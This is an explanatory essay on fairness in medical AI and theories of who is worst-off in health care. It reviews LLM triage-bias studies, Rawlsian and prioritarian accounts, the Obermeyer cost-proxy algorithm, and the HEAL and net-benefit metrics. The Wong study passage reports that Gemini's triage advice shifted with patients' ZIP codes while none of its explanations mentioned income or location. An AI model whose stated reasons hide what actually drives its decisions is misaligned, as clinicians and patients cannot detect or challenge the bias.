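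Some of the same researchers studied stomach and bowel complaints in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025). Ten models answered four questions about each of 100 cases, first with no patient background and then with 33 different backgrounds. The largest differences were in referrals for mental health assessment. The odds of a referral were 1.49 times as high for patients labelled as low-income as for those with no label, and 1.48 times as high for the unemployed. If the models referred 20 in 100 patients without a label, they would refer about 27 in 100 labelled as low-income. A referral could help a poor patient, or it could mean that a doctor takes their bowel disease less seriously.

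Newer models sometimes favour poor patients. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same symptoms, a two-week headache with blurred vision and nausea, which needs urgent attention. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23 per cent of patients to the emergency room when they said they lived in one of the city's nicer postcodes, and 73 per cent when they said they lived in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63 per cent of patients with private insurance through a finance job and all uninsured patients. GPT-5.4-mini's rates ranged only from 87 to 100 per cent, with uninsured patients at both extremes, so they show no clear pattern by class.

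Wong then replaced every mention of money with an American ZIP code. Across six pairs of rich and poor areas, Gemini sent 75.1 per cent of patients from the poorer areas to the emergency room and 63.7 per cent from the richer ones. The other two models showed no reliable difference. None of Gemini's 2,100 explanations for these decisions mentioned income or location, so a hospital that read only the explanations would not have noticed the difference in treatment.

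There is a case for what Gemini did, because American emergency departments have to treat people who cannot pay, while an uninsured patient may never get the specialist appointment that a model recommends. Wong took this argument seriously but objected that a ZIP code describes an area, not one patient's access to care, and that patients can't challenge an assumption nobody tells them about. The symptoms were also urgent for everyone, so the richer patients got worse advice than they should have. Sending everyone to the emergency department was both the best advice for the poor and the advice that treated everyone alike. For a milder complaint, the best advice for the poor would differ from equal advice. An emergency visit might be the only care a poor patient can get, or it might bring a large bill for no benefit, and a test that checks only whether the advice changes with income can't distinguish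 between these cases.

The result can also depend on which sign of poverty a researcher picks. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, had models rate the urgency of 352 recorded visits to a children's emergency department on a five-level scale. They then added one label at a time and told the models to ignore it. The table shows how often one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its rating.

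| Label added | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Low-deprivation neighbourhood | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| High-deprivation neighbourhood | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |

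Each label for a poorer child led to more urgent ratings than its better-off counterpart. But compared with no label, lack of insurance mostly made the ratings less urgent, and homelessness mostly made them more urgent. A researcher could therefore report that the model neglects poor children or that it favours them, depending on whether they measured poverty only by insurance or only by housing. Extra training on triage cases made the same model much more consistent, and about 95 per cent of its ratings stayed the same when Aljohani and colleagues added socio-economic labels. A larger medical model, MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, changed its rating about 70 per cent of the time.

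A model's preferences on race and class can also favour different patients. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) asked a GPT-5 model to choose between two patients for a scarce service, such as a place with a complex care team, in 30,618 comparisons. They told it that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, and they varied race and occupation independently to estimate the effect of each. With everything else equal, the model would pick a Black patient over a white one about 66 per cent of the time, and a patient in a high-status job over an hourly worker only about 30 per cent of the time.

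If the two effects simply combine, a Black banker's odds of selection against a white cleaner are about one to two. A test that varied only race would show that the model strongly favours Black patients but miss that the banker usually loses to the cleaner. Between two equally rich bankers, the model still strongly favours the Black one. Someone who ranks people by income and wealth has no reason to endorse that preference. Mills might have seen a reason in the history of racial domination, but a hospital that agreed with him would have to adopt the policy openly rather than leave it to a model whose preferences nobody chose.

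## Are the worst-off the people in the worst health?

Gandhi and Balas told their model that both patients had the same need. In a real hospital, one patient is usually sicker than the other, and many doctors would help the sicker one first, regardless of income. Rawls's ranking doesn't justify this because it leaves out health. A bus driver on dialysis ranks the same as a healthy one on the same pay.

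### Rawls's healthy citizens

Rawls deliberately left illness out of his theory. He wanted fair terms for people who cooperate over a complete life, and he assumed that all of them were well enough to do so. Lowry (2018), in *Sen's Capability Critique*, objects that a theory must be able to register an inequality before we can use it to judge whether the inequality is unfair.

Rawls admitted that illness or accident can make his assumption untrue of some people, temporarily or permanently. Sophia Isako Wong of Long Island University recounts that he doubted his theory could settle what society owes them. She argues that people behind the veil of ignorance would be irrational to exclude those with severe cognitive disabilities. If the veil hid their health as well as their class, any of them might turn out to have such a disability.

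Adding health to the measure of who is worst-off is the obvious fix, but the difference principle could then demand extreme sacrifices for the sickest people. The economist Kenneth Arrow raised this problem in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). He imagined medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. Maximin would apparently require a society to adopt them.

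Rawls replied that such cases do not arise for a whole society. He was assuming that whatever improves the prospects of the better-off also improves those of the worst-off. Arrow thought this clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He added that if it were true, maximin would recommend the same policies as maximising total satisfaction, and Rawls would have no disagreement with the utilitarians.

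The bioethicists Sharp and Millum, in *Prioritarianism for Global Health Investments*, reject maximin in health care for a similar reason, quoting the philosopher Norman Daniels's phrase "bottomless pit". Suppose one more day of life support costs as much as five hip replacements. The patient on life support is the worst-off, so maximin requires paying for the day. She will still be the worst-off tomorrow, so maximin will require paying again. Like most writers on the subject, Sharp and Millum prefer prioritarianism.

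### Daniels and fair opportunity

Daniels places illness elsewhere in Rawls's theory, under fair equality of opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care* sets out his argument. He defines health as normal functioning, the absence of significant disease or disability. Disease narrows the range of lives a person can reasonably choose, as when epilepsy rules out driving for a living. If a society owes its members fair opportunity, it therefore owes them what keeps them functioning normally, including medical care and a fair distribution of the income and education that affect health.

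Rawls's principle mainly concerned access to jobs and offices, so Daniels had to widen it to cover the rest of life. Rawls seems to have accepted the extension in his later work.

On this account, sick people have a claim because illness takes opportunities from them, whether or not they are among the least advantaged. But this does not determine whom to treat first. People can agree that those in the worst health deserve some priority and still disagree about how much, when others would gain far more from the same money. Daniels thought no principle would settle this, so he proposed a procedure. Decision-makers should give reasons that the people affected could accept, publish them, revise decisions when new evidence appears, and make sure that someone enforces these conditions. A hospital that followed this advice would have to publish its reasons for preferring Model 2 to Model 1, but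 the procedure would not provide those reasons.

In *Rawlsian Justice and the Social Determinants of Health*, Fishman and MacKay think Rawls's principles need changing. Between 2001 and 2014, American men in the poorest 1 per cent could expect to live 14.6 years less than men in the richest 1 per cent, and health improves with income all the way up. Fishman and MacKay would add the "social bases of health", the features of institutions that improve people's health, to Rawls's list of primary goods. They would also add a principle, ranked above fair opportunity, requiring a society to arrange these features to do the most for the health of people at the bottom of this gradient.

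Daniels had considered putting health on the list but decided against it, partly because legislators would then have to trade health against income. Fishman and MacKay reply that facing those trade-offs is better than ignoring them. Their principle would reject a policy that raised the pay of the poorest but widened the income gap so much that their health declined, whereas Rawls's difference principle might approve it.

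In this version, the worst-off are the social class with the worst health. This definition suits a finance ministry better than a hospital, where a rich patient may be dying of a rare disease and a poor one may have a sprained ankle.

### Three ways to be the sickest

Health economists often measure health over time in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in perfect health counts as 1, a year in a state half as good counts as 0.5, and death counts as 0. The three patients below are invented. Ruth has crippling arthritis and will live another ten years. Victor feels almost well but has a tumour that will kill him in a year. Nina has had a painful disease since birth and will live to 70.

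| Patient | Health now | QALYs so far | QALYs to come if untreated | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 82 | 0.2 | 70 | 2 | 72 |
| Victor, 60 | 0.9 | 55 | 0.9 | 55.9 |
| Nina, 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 35 |

Ruth is the worst off by the current severity of her condition, Victor by his prospects, and Nina by health over her whole life. The hospital in our running example ranked its groups by the healthy years that members can expect over a lifetime, so its "sickest" group consists of people like Nina. Sorting patients by severity would have put different people in that group, and Model 2 might not have been the best model for them.

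There is strong public support for giving priority to people in worse health. Sharp and Millum describe surveys from five countries in which people valued health gains more when the patient started from a worse condition. They rated raising someone from totally bedridden to able to sit for part of the day 28 times as highly as raising someone from moderate to slight difficulty in moving about, although the benefit to each person was supposed to be equal. These ratings concern a patient's condition at one time, so they do not show how people would compare whole lives.

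The Norwegian researcher Trygve Ottersen argues that the worse off are those who will have had fewer QALYs by the time they die. Ottersen, Mæstad and Norheim (2014), in *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting*, asked people to weigh this concern against the size of the benefit. The median respondent valued a QALY 3.3 times as much for someone with a lifetime total of 10 as for someone with 70, and 2.5 times as much for someone with 25 as for someone with 70. Respondents disagreed fundamentally, so the medians do not represent a consensus. The medians are also far from maximin, since even at a weight of 3.3, four QALYs for the person with 70 count for more than one QALY for the person with 10.

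In *Why Health-Related Inequalities Matter and which Ones Do*, Voorhoeve reports that a Norwegian committee on health priorities proposed paying up to three times as much for a healthy year when it goes to someone with little good health over their lifetime. The proposal favours treatments for conditions that often strike the young, such as bacterial meningitis, or that cause lifelong disability.

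This kind of priority also helps with an old complaint against QALYs. Suppose two people each need an operation to live another 20 years, and one of them uses a wheelchair, so each of her years counts as 0.7 QALYs. Saving her yields 14 QALYs and saving the other person yields 20, so a hospital that maximises QALYs would discriminate against her. But if the hospital counts each of her years as 1 QALY, curing someone's paralysis appears to achieve nothing. John, Millum and Wasserman argue that moderate priority for the worse off can avoid both problems. In this example, a weight of about 1.4 on the disabled patient's QALYs would make the two lives count equally, and a cure for paralysis would still have value.

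### Does the shape of a life matter?

Herlitz, in *Against lifetime QALY prioritarianism*, accepts that the worse off should have priority but denies that adding up QALYs can identify them. He describes three people with mental illness who each live for 80 years and have 55 QALYs. The first person's illness improves with age, the second's stays the same, and the third's gets worse. Herlitz judges the third the worst off and the first the best off, and he cites surveys in which people prefer lives that improve.

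Herlitz gives a starker example, in which one person dies at 40 and another lives to 80, but both have 35 QALYs. He finds it absurd to give them equal priority, because the second had 40 more years to see children grow up, to love and to be loved.

This case is weaker than it looks. The person who lives to 80 must have an average health weight of about 0.44, and researchers often set such weights by asking people how many years of life they would give up for full health. If 0.44 is right, people would trade 80 years in that condition for 35 healthy ones, so ranking the two lives equally is not absurd. Someone who thinks the longer life is clearly better probably thinks the weight is too low.

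More tentatively, Herlitz argues that illness is worse for people who live among the healthy. He compares two imagined countries. In both, half the population is healthy until 40 and then declines. The other half has perfect health for 80 years in the first country, but gets cancer and dies early in the second. Ranking people by lifetime QALYs gives the declining half the same priority in both countries. Herlitz would give higher priority to those in the first, partly because being in poor health among healthier people can keep them from opportunities and from taking part in politics.

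Sharp and Millum doubt that the shape of a life makes much difference in practice. Across a population, they expect extreme poverty, severe illness and early death to outweigh it, and measuring it would require much more data. That seems right for a ministry comparing malaria with heart disease, but it is less convincing for a hospital comparing two patients with similar totals, such as Herlitz's example of one who is recovering and one who is getting worse.

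### Does past suffering count?

The health economist Erik Nord objects to lifetime totals for a different reason. He thinks only present and future health should matter, and he calls past suffering "sunk costs" because nothing a hospital does now can change it. Suppose Nina has a neighbour of the same age who was healthy until he developed the same disease last week, with the same outlook. Nord would give the two equal priority, but Ottersen would put Nina first.

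The philosopher Frances Kamm distinguishes need from urgency. Urgency depends on how badly off people will soon be without help, so Victor, who will soon be dead, and Ruth, who will go on suffering, both have urgent claims. Need is greatest for those who will have had the least "adequate conscious life" when they die. If Nina's painful years count as adequate, she will have had 70 adequate years and Victor 61, so he has the greater need. If her painful years don't count, Nina has the greater need.

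Sharp and Millum reject Nord's view and give three arguments for looking at whole lives:

- Fairness concerns people, not parts of their lives. It may be unfair to give a large benefit to one of two similar people, but nobody is wronged if the same person gets a large benefit one year and nothing the next.
- A year of illness is just as bad for the person who has it whether it falls in 2000 or in 2012.
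- A benefit at one time can make up for a hardship at another, as when someone takes extra shifts to pay for a comfortable retirement. To know whether anything has made up for a hardship, we have to look at the rest of the person's life.

The last argument seems to me the best answer to Nord.

Fairness between people often depends on what happened in the past. For instance, colleagues ask who worked the last three Christmases before they decide who works the next. This differs from deciding whether a project is still worth finishing, where past spending is a sunk cost.

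Urgency is harder to dismiss. Sharp and Millum discuss a case they call Extreme Pain, in which a doctor has one dose of painkiller for two injured patients. One has had chronic pain for many years and is now in considerable pain. The other has never had such pain before but is now in far worse pain. Many people would treat the second patient, although the first has had the worse life.

To allow for this, Sharp and Millum revise the lifetime view so that the value of a benefit depends both on how badly the person's life goes overall and on how badly off the person is when the benefit arrives. The second patient's pain gets extra weight because it is so bad, not because it is happening today. This explains the intuition but does not settle the case. The answer depends on how much worse the first patient's life is and how much worse the second patient's pain is, and Sharp and Millum do not say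 how to weigh these against each other.

### The total advantage view

Sharp and Millum base their total advantage view on the idea that the worst-off are the people with the greatest disadvantage over their whole lives. They add three claims, about early death, uncertainty and disadvantages other than ill health.

Measures of lifetime well-being count early death like any other loss. If two people live equally well until 20, and one then dies while the other lives happily to 80, the one who died is worse off by 60 good years. Years after death count as zero, and years in a state worse than death count as less than zero.

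They compare a healthy child who dies at five with someone who dies at 50, using the weights behind disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). On this scale, 0 is perfect health and 1 is death, the reverse of QALY weights. The 50-year-old would need an illness with an average weight of 0.9 throughout life to have had only five healthy years. Only 18 of the 220 conditions on the list have a weight of 0.5 or more. The highest is acute schizophrenia, at 0.756, and someone who had it from birth to 50 would still have had the equivalent of 12.2 healthy years, compared with the child's five.

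Sharp and Millum (2015), in *The Post-2015 Development Agenda*, conclude that no one who lives to 50 has had a worse life overall than a child who dies at five. This is too strong, because the scale stops at 1 and so cannot represent states worse than death, which their own theory allows for. The list also rates one condition at a time, though a person can have several. In their longer paper they write "virtually no one", which the figures support.

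They infer that donors should keep spending on the infections and birth complications that kill children, even as heart disease and cancer make up more of the world's illness. Barsdorf and Millum apply the same view to research funding in *The Social Value of Health Research and the Worst Off*.

One objection is that this makes a newborn's death worse than a young adult's, which many people find hard to believe. Sharp and Millum reply that how badly off people are differs from how much we can benefit them. A newborn who dies has had the least life, but saving the newborn may be a smaller benefit than saving a five-year-old, because a newborn has no plans or lasting desires that connect it to its future.

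Sharp and Millum claim that when outcomes are uncertain, how badly off people are depends on what will actually happen to them without help, not on their chances. Suppose 100 patients each have an even chance of a severe or a mild illness. A hospital can give all of them a drug that helps only in severe cases or one that helps only in mild cases, and the two drugs bring equal benefits. If the hospital judges by each patient's prospects, the drugs are equally good. But about 50 people will become severely ill, and Sharp and Millum think these people have the stronger claim, so the hospital should choose the first drug.

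This seems to conflict with the insurance example, where comparing outcomes under maximin counted against having any insurance. Sharp and Millum avoid that result by rejecting maximin. In the example, five members paid premiums and the company refused their valid claims. Sharp and Millum can give extra weight to those lost premiums and still approve of the policy, because it rescues 45 others who would have been almost as badly off.

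Hospitals rarely know outcomes in advance. If a model gives two women the same 50 per cent risk of breast cancer, Sharp and Millum would have the hospital treat them alike until it learns more, even if only one will become ill. The risk score is then evidence about who is worst off, and a woman who develops cancer despite a low score was already among the worst-off when the model scored her.

### Health alone, or everything?

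Sharp and Millum's most disputed claim is that every significant disadvantage, including poverty, danger and lack of schooling, counts when a health service decides who is worst off. They give two main reasons. First, friendship, knowledge and freedom improve a life in ways that do not reduce to health, so someone can be badly off without being ill. Second, the harm an illness does depends on the rest of a person's life. They quote the philosopher John Broome's observation that asthma is less bad for people in good housing and blindness less bad for people with internet access.

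People who count only health often argue that it is special because so many opportunities depend on it. Sharp and Millum reply that many opportunities also depend on economic security, and that people reasonably trade health for other things, as when a dying patient gives up an extra week in hospital to be at home.

Another argument is that each public service should pursue its own goal, so a health ministry should care only about health. Sharp and Millum reply that a ministry whose only goal was to improve health could still consider poverty when deciding whose health to improve first. This also explains how the manager who picked Model 1 could justify ranking patients by income when giving out medical care. A poor patient can have a stronger claim to care because her life is going worse overall, and because the same illness will probably do her more harm.

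The best defence of judging who is worst-off by health alone is practical. Health records already exist, using them takes less extra data than a broader measure would, and the public largely accepts them as a basis for medical decisions. Poor health also tends to go with poverty, so a ranking by health will include many of the poor. Sharp and Millum accept that health measures may be the best available for now, but they want researchers to develop a better one, perhaps from existing poverty indices that combine health, schooling and living standards.

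For a hospital, the practical defence is strong for severity of illness but weaker for poverty. Staff can see how ill a patient is, but poverty and ill health are linked only on average, so the link may not hold for a particular patient. Poor patients who seldom see a doctor can also look healthier in their records than they are, as happened with the villagers whom Model 1 missed.

### An old patient and a young one

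Suppose the hospital has one place left in its care programme and two candidates. Walter is 80, has a comfortable pension and has severe heart failure. He is breathless even at rest and will die in a year without the programme. Lena is 20 and lives on 9,000 a year. She has a kidney disease that tires her now and will kill her at 30 without the programme. Walter's current health is 0.2, and his lifetime total will be 70 QALYs. Lena's current health is 0.7, and her lifetime total will be 25.

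| Rule | Who is worse off | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity now | Walter | Health of 0.2 against 0.7 |
| Worst prospects, or Nord's present and future health | Walter | 0.2 QALYs to come against 7 |
| Kamm's urgency | Walter | He will die within a year |
| Kamm's need | Lena | 30 years of life against 81 |
| Fewest lifetime QALYs | Lena | 25 against 70 |
| Total advantage | Lena | Far less healthy life, and poor as well |
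| Income | Lena | 9,000 a year against a comfortable pension |

Daniels's theory does not fit neatly into the table. In *Justice between Age Groups*, he points out that everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so sharing care between the old and the young is like one prudent person planning for a whole life. He measures opportunity relative to age, which protects Walter, who has lost most of what an 80-year-old can normally do. But a prudent planner would probably spend more on reaching old age than on extending it, which favours Lena.

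Except under maximin, who gets the place in the programme also depends on how much each person would gain. A manager who used the median weight from Ottersen and colleagues' survey would count a gain of 1 QALY for Lena as 2.5. The manager would therefore choose her if Walter would gain 2 QALYs, but choose him if he would gain 3. Under maximin applied to lifetime health, Lena would get the place however little she gained.

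Sharp and Millum meant their view for large budget decisions, not for a doctor at the bedside. A rule for admitting patients to a programme falls somewhere between the two. The managers who write it are making policy and can reasonably consider how patients' whole lives go, but a doctor who sees Walter struggling for breath should relieve him whether or not the rule gives him a place in the programme.

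The case is easy in one respect, because Lena has less lifetime health and is also poorer. If Walter had been poor all his life and Lena came from a rich family, a manager who ranked patients by income would switch to Walter. The total advantage view would probably still favour Lena. Poverty would have to take away almost two-thirds of the value of every year Walter lived to make his 70 healthy years equivalent to her 25.

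## How have medical AI systems been judged by what they do for the least healthy?

Many American health systems run care programmes like the invented hospital's. These "high-risk care management" programmes give patients with complicated illnesses extra nurses and appointments, and use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one software product's scores and the medical records of the patients it had scored, data that outside researchers can rarely get.

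### A program that ranked patients by cost

The algorithm's stated purpose was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for a care programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

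*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a review of seven disputed medical algorithms by Coots, Linn and colleagues, notes that the scores predicted cost accurately for both races. The problem was using cost as a measure of need. Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but the gap in illness was much wider, with 1.90 active chronic illnesses against 1.20. Black patients also saw doctors in clinics less often and went to the emergency room more. Untreated illness adds nothing to a patient's bills, so an algorithm that predicts cost will rate an untreated patient as healthier than a treated one with the same illness.

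Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction. According to NIHCM, an American health policy foundation, they replaced patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until the last person admitted from each race was equally healthy. This raised Black patients' share of the places from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, or 288 more places in a programme of 1,000.

The program's maker repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* reports that Black patients in this larger sample had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that the difference fell by 84 per cent, to fewer than 8,000, when the researchers trained a new version to predict a mixture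 of health and cost.

Swapping patients by race helps only Black patients, so a white farm worker who seldom sees a doctor would still miss out. Changing what the program predicts helps anyone whose illnesses cost less than usual, whatever the reason. Someone who thinks the worst-off are the people in the worst health should prefer the second remedy, and can see the comparison by race as how researchers found the fault.

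Neither remedy reaches people who are missing from the data. Everyone in the original sample had commercial insurance or Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans. The gap between illness and spending is presumably widest among people with no insurance.

Medicare also uses spending as a stand-in for need. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that Medicare's formulas for paying private insurers rely on past spending, which is lower for some groups because they have less access to doctors. Insurers that cover these groups then receive less money than their members' health would justify. Using claims from more than 4.3 million people, researchers tried rewriting the formula so that payments for certain racial and ethnic groups met a "fair spending" target, and also tried adjusting the payments afterwards. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment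 Algorithms* concludes that a formula can meet such targets while predicting spending just as well overall.

### Whose pain the scale was made for

Replacing cost with a count of illnesses helps, but a diagnosis also requires a visit to a doctor, and the doctor's measure of severity can be inaccurate. Doctors commonly grade knee arthritis from an X-ray, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago among white British people. Black Americans report more knee pain than white Americans with the same grade, and many specialists attribute the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

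American researchers tested that explanation in 2021 with X-rays from 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict the pain each patient reported, whereas earlier programs had learned to copy the doctor's grade. The grade accounted for 9 per cent of the gap in pain between Black and other patients, and the network's score for 43 per cent. Much of the unexplained pain therefore had a cause visible in the knee that the grading scale left out. The network also explained about twice as much of the gap between richer and poorer patients as the grade did.

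If hospitals considered patients with severe pain for knee replacement using the network's score instead of the old grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would rise from 11 to 22 per cent. The researchers did not test whether those patients would do well after surgery, and they could not say which features of the knee the network had picked up. Even so, a hospital that ranked arthritis patients by the old grade would have put many Black patients too low on the list.

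Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, use the knee network to defend what they call affirmative algorithms, which work better for disadvantaged groups than for others. They assume for the sake of argument that the network is more accurate for Black patients than for white ones, which nobody has shown. By standard fairness measures, that difference would be unfair. They reply that patients can complain only about the final decision, which a doctor makes with the algorithm's help. If the old scale serves white patients well and the network makes up for the scale's failings with Black patients, the diagnoses may end up equally good for both.

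The argument depends heavily on how doctors use the system. Grote and Keeling worry that clinicians who have to apply a different standard to each group will make more mistakes. They also cite a criminal justice experiment in which people shown the same risk score judged Black defendants more harshly than white ones. A doctor could undo the network's advantage in the same way, so a hospital would have to check doctors' diagnoses as well as the software.

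### HEAL, a score for helping the least healthy

Few researchers check what their models do for disadvantaged patients. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026), a review of 121 studies, found that 105 of them did not mention equity. Even among the 166 articles on AI and health equity covered by *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity* (2026), only 13 per cent defined health equity.

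A group at Google proposed a definition and a test. Health equity, on its account, means that everyone has a fair opportunity to be as healthy as possible, so a medical tool should work especially well for people whose health is worst. Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues (2024), in *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)*, turned this into a procedure with four steps:

1. Choose the factors linked to unequal health, such as age or race, and a measure of how well the tool performs.
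2. Rank the groups by their existing health.
3. Measure the tool's performance for each group.
4. Estimate how likely it is that the tool performs better for groups in worse health.

They tried the procedure on a model that takes three photographs and a short medical history and lists the most likely of 288 skin conditions. The test used 5,420 cases from primary care in the United States and skin cancer clinics in Australia. They counted the model as right if its first three suggestions included the diagnosis that a panel of dermatologists thought most likely.

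The researchers ranked the groups' health by the burden of skin disease in each. For sex and age they measured this burden in DALYs, which include years lived with illness, but for race and ethnicity they counted only years lost to early death. They then calculated a rank correlation that is positive when the model tends to do better for groups in worse health. They repeated this on many random resamples of the cases, and the HEAL score is the share of resamples in which the correlation was positive.

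| Groups | Conditions | HEAL score |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | All | 80.5% |
| Sex | All | 92.1% |
| Age | All | 0.0% |
| Age | Skin cancers | 73.8% |

People over 70 have the worst health from skin conditions other than cancer, but the model did not work best for them. The model would have passed a test that checked only race and sex.

With only two sexes, a score of 92.1 per cent means that the model did better for the sex with more skin disease in about 92 of every 100 resamples. The score does not measure how much better, so a lead of a tenth of a percentage point would score close to 100 per cent if the test included enough cases.

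The same calculation works for the invented hospital, with sensitivity as the measure of performance. The table lists the groups from least to most healthy, by healthy years, and ranks each group's sensitivity.

| Group | Now | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest | 3rd | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
| Low-income | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Small intersectional subgroup | 4th | 4th | 4th | 4th |
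| Everyone else | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| Rank correlation | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Model 2 scores best, as it should on a measure designed to favour the least healthy. Model 3 finds 15 more of every 100 subgroup patients in need than the current model does, but it scores the same because no group changes its place in the order.

HEAL gives priority to people in poor health, but it is not a version of maximin, because a tool can get a perfect score while working worst for the least healthy group. Suppose there are six groups, and a tool works worst for the least healthy but, among the other five, works better the less healthy the group is. The rank correlation is then about 0.14, and if the same order appeared in every resample, the tool would score 100 per cent.

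### Which group has the worst health?

Much depends on the second step, the ranking by health, and more than one ranking is defensible. In the United States, white people get melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, more often than Black people. But Black patients tend to be diagnosed later and are less likely to survive. *Technology innovation to reduce health inequality in skin diagnosis* (Khatun, Spinelli and Colecchia, 2024) gives five-year survival rates of 72.2 per cent for African Americans and 89.6 per cent for white patients.

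Suppose that among 100,000 white people 30 get melanoma and 3 die of it, and that among 100,000 Black people 3 get it and 1 dies. White people lose more years of life to melanoma per head of population, so a ranking by total burden puts them in the worst health. But a Black patient with melanoma has a one in three chance of dying, against one in ten for a white patient. A developer who ranked groups by total burden would try to make a melanoma tool work best for white people, who are the socially advantaged group.

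Spitz and colleagues measured burden per 100,000 people, which suits a health ministry deciding which diseases to work on better than it suits a diagnostic tool, since everyone who needs a melanoma diagnosis already has melanoma. For such a tool, patients' prospects once they are ill seem a better guide to who is worst-off.

### Raising the score by harming people

A developer can also raise the HEAL score without helping anyone, which is another case of levelling down. In *HEAL*, an article introducing the method, Schaekermann and Horn (2024) give an example with two groups, A and B, of which A is in worse health. Two models are each right 75 per cent of the time for A, but the first is right 70 per cent of the time for B and the second 80 per cent. The first scores higher because it does better for A than for B, even though it is no better for A than the second model and is worse for B.

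To prevent it, they recommend using the score together with a Pareto condition, under which no change may make performance or outcomes worse for any group than they are now. A company already using the second model could then not replace it with the first.

As stated, the condition compares a new model only with the status quo. If the company's current tool is right 65 per cent of the time for both groups, both new models are better for everyone, so the condition permits either and HEAL still favours the worse one. Comparing the new models with each other as well would solve this.

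A harder problem arises when places are scarce. Obermeyer and colleagues' simulated correction gave sicker Black patients places that had gone to others. If some of the white patients who lost a place also needed one, the correction lowered sensitivity for white patients and would violate the Pareto condition. The condition suits a skin app, which can serve one more user without turning another away, but in a programme with a fixed number of places it would protect the patients who already have them.

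### Counting what each group gains

HEAL measures whether a tool is accurate for the least healthy, but accuracy may not show who benefits. Coots and colleagues illustrate this with lung cancer screening in the United States, where Black men get lung cancer and die of it more often than men of any other racial or ethnic group. They used a model that estimates each person's risk, and assumed that a scan is worth its costs and harms for anyone whose risk is above 2 per cent.

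With that cutoff for everyone, the model misses 44 per cent of Hispanic people with lung cancer, 28 per cent of Asian people, 13 per cent of white people and 10 per cent of Black people. Judged by sensitivity, Hispanic people are the worst-off group and Black people the best-off. To equalise the miss rates at about 15 per cent, a hospital would have to scan Hispanic people with a risk above 1.1 per cent, but Black people only if their risk was above 2.3 per cent. That would mean scanning many Hispanic people for whom the scan does more harm than good, and turning away Black people who would benefit. Coots and colleagues conclude that designers should compare what happens to people under each option.

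Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, offer a way to do this group by group. Their measure is

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + (λ ÷ N) × (TP − FP × t ÷ (1 − t))

N is the number of people in the group, and π is the share who will get the disease. TP is the number of people the model correctly selects for treatment, and FP is the number it selects unnecessarily. The threshold t is the risk at which treatment is just worth having, and λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. A group scores 1 if nobody will get the disease and nobody has unnecessary treatment, and 0 if everybody will get it and nobody has treatment.

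Suppose 600 people in a group of 10,000 will develop diabetes. With no model, the group's score is 0.94, or 9,400 per 10,000. A model refers 400 of the 600 to a course on diet and exercise, along with 700 people who do not need it. If t is 15 per cent, each unnecessary referral cancels out about 0.18 of a correct one, so the 700 cancel out 124 and leave 276. If the course prevents 58 per cent of cases, the score rises by 160 to 9,560 per 10,000.

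The older measure of net benefit left out the first term of the formula, 1 − π, because it is the same for every model. Without that term, every group scores zero when nobody is treated, even though doing nothing is much worse for a group with a lot of disease. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues restored it so that the score reflects both how well off each group is and how much a model helps.

They tested the measure on 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large British health study, using the threshold and the figure for the course's effect from the example above. The table gives scores per 10,000 people.

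| Ethnicity | No model | Model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The worst-off group gained most, and nobody lost. Sending a random 5 per cent of people on the course also narrowed the gap between Asian and white patients, but only by harming both groups. The real model closed only about a ninth of that gap, which illustrates how little a prediction can do about the causes of diabetes.

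Asian patients would have lost 32 of their 55 points if the model had left out ethnicity, because it would have underestimated their risk. Coots and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a similar American case, where the decision was whether to offer a blood test for diabetes. Including race changed the advice for only 6 per cent of people, most of them near the threshold, and raised the total benefit by 0.2 per cent. They point out that using race also has drawbacks, such as stigma. On these figures, the case for using ethnicity looks strong for the British course but weak for the American test.

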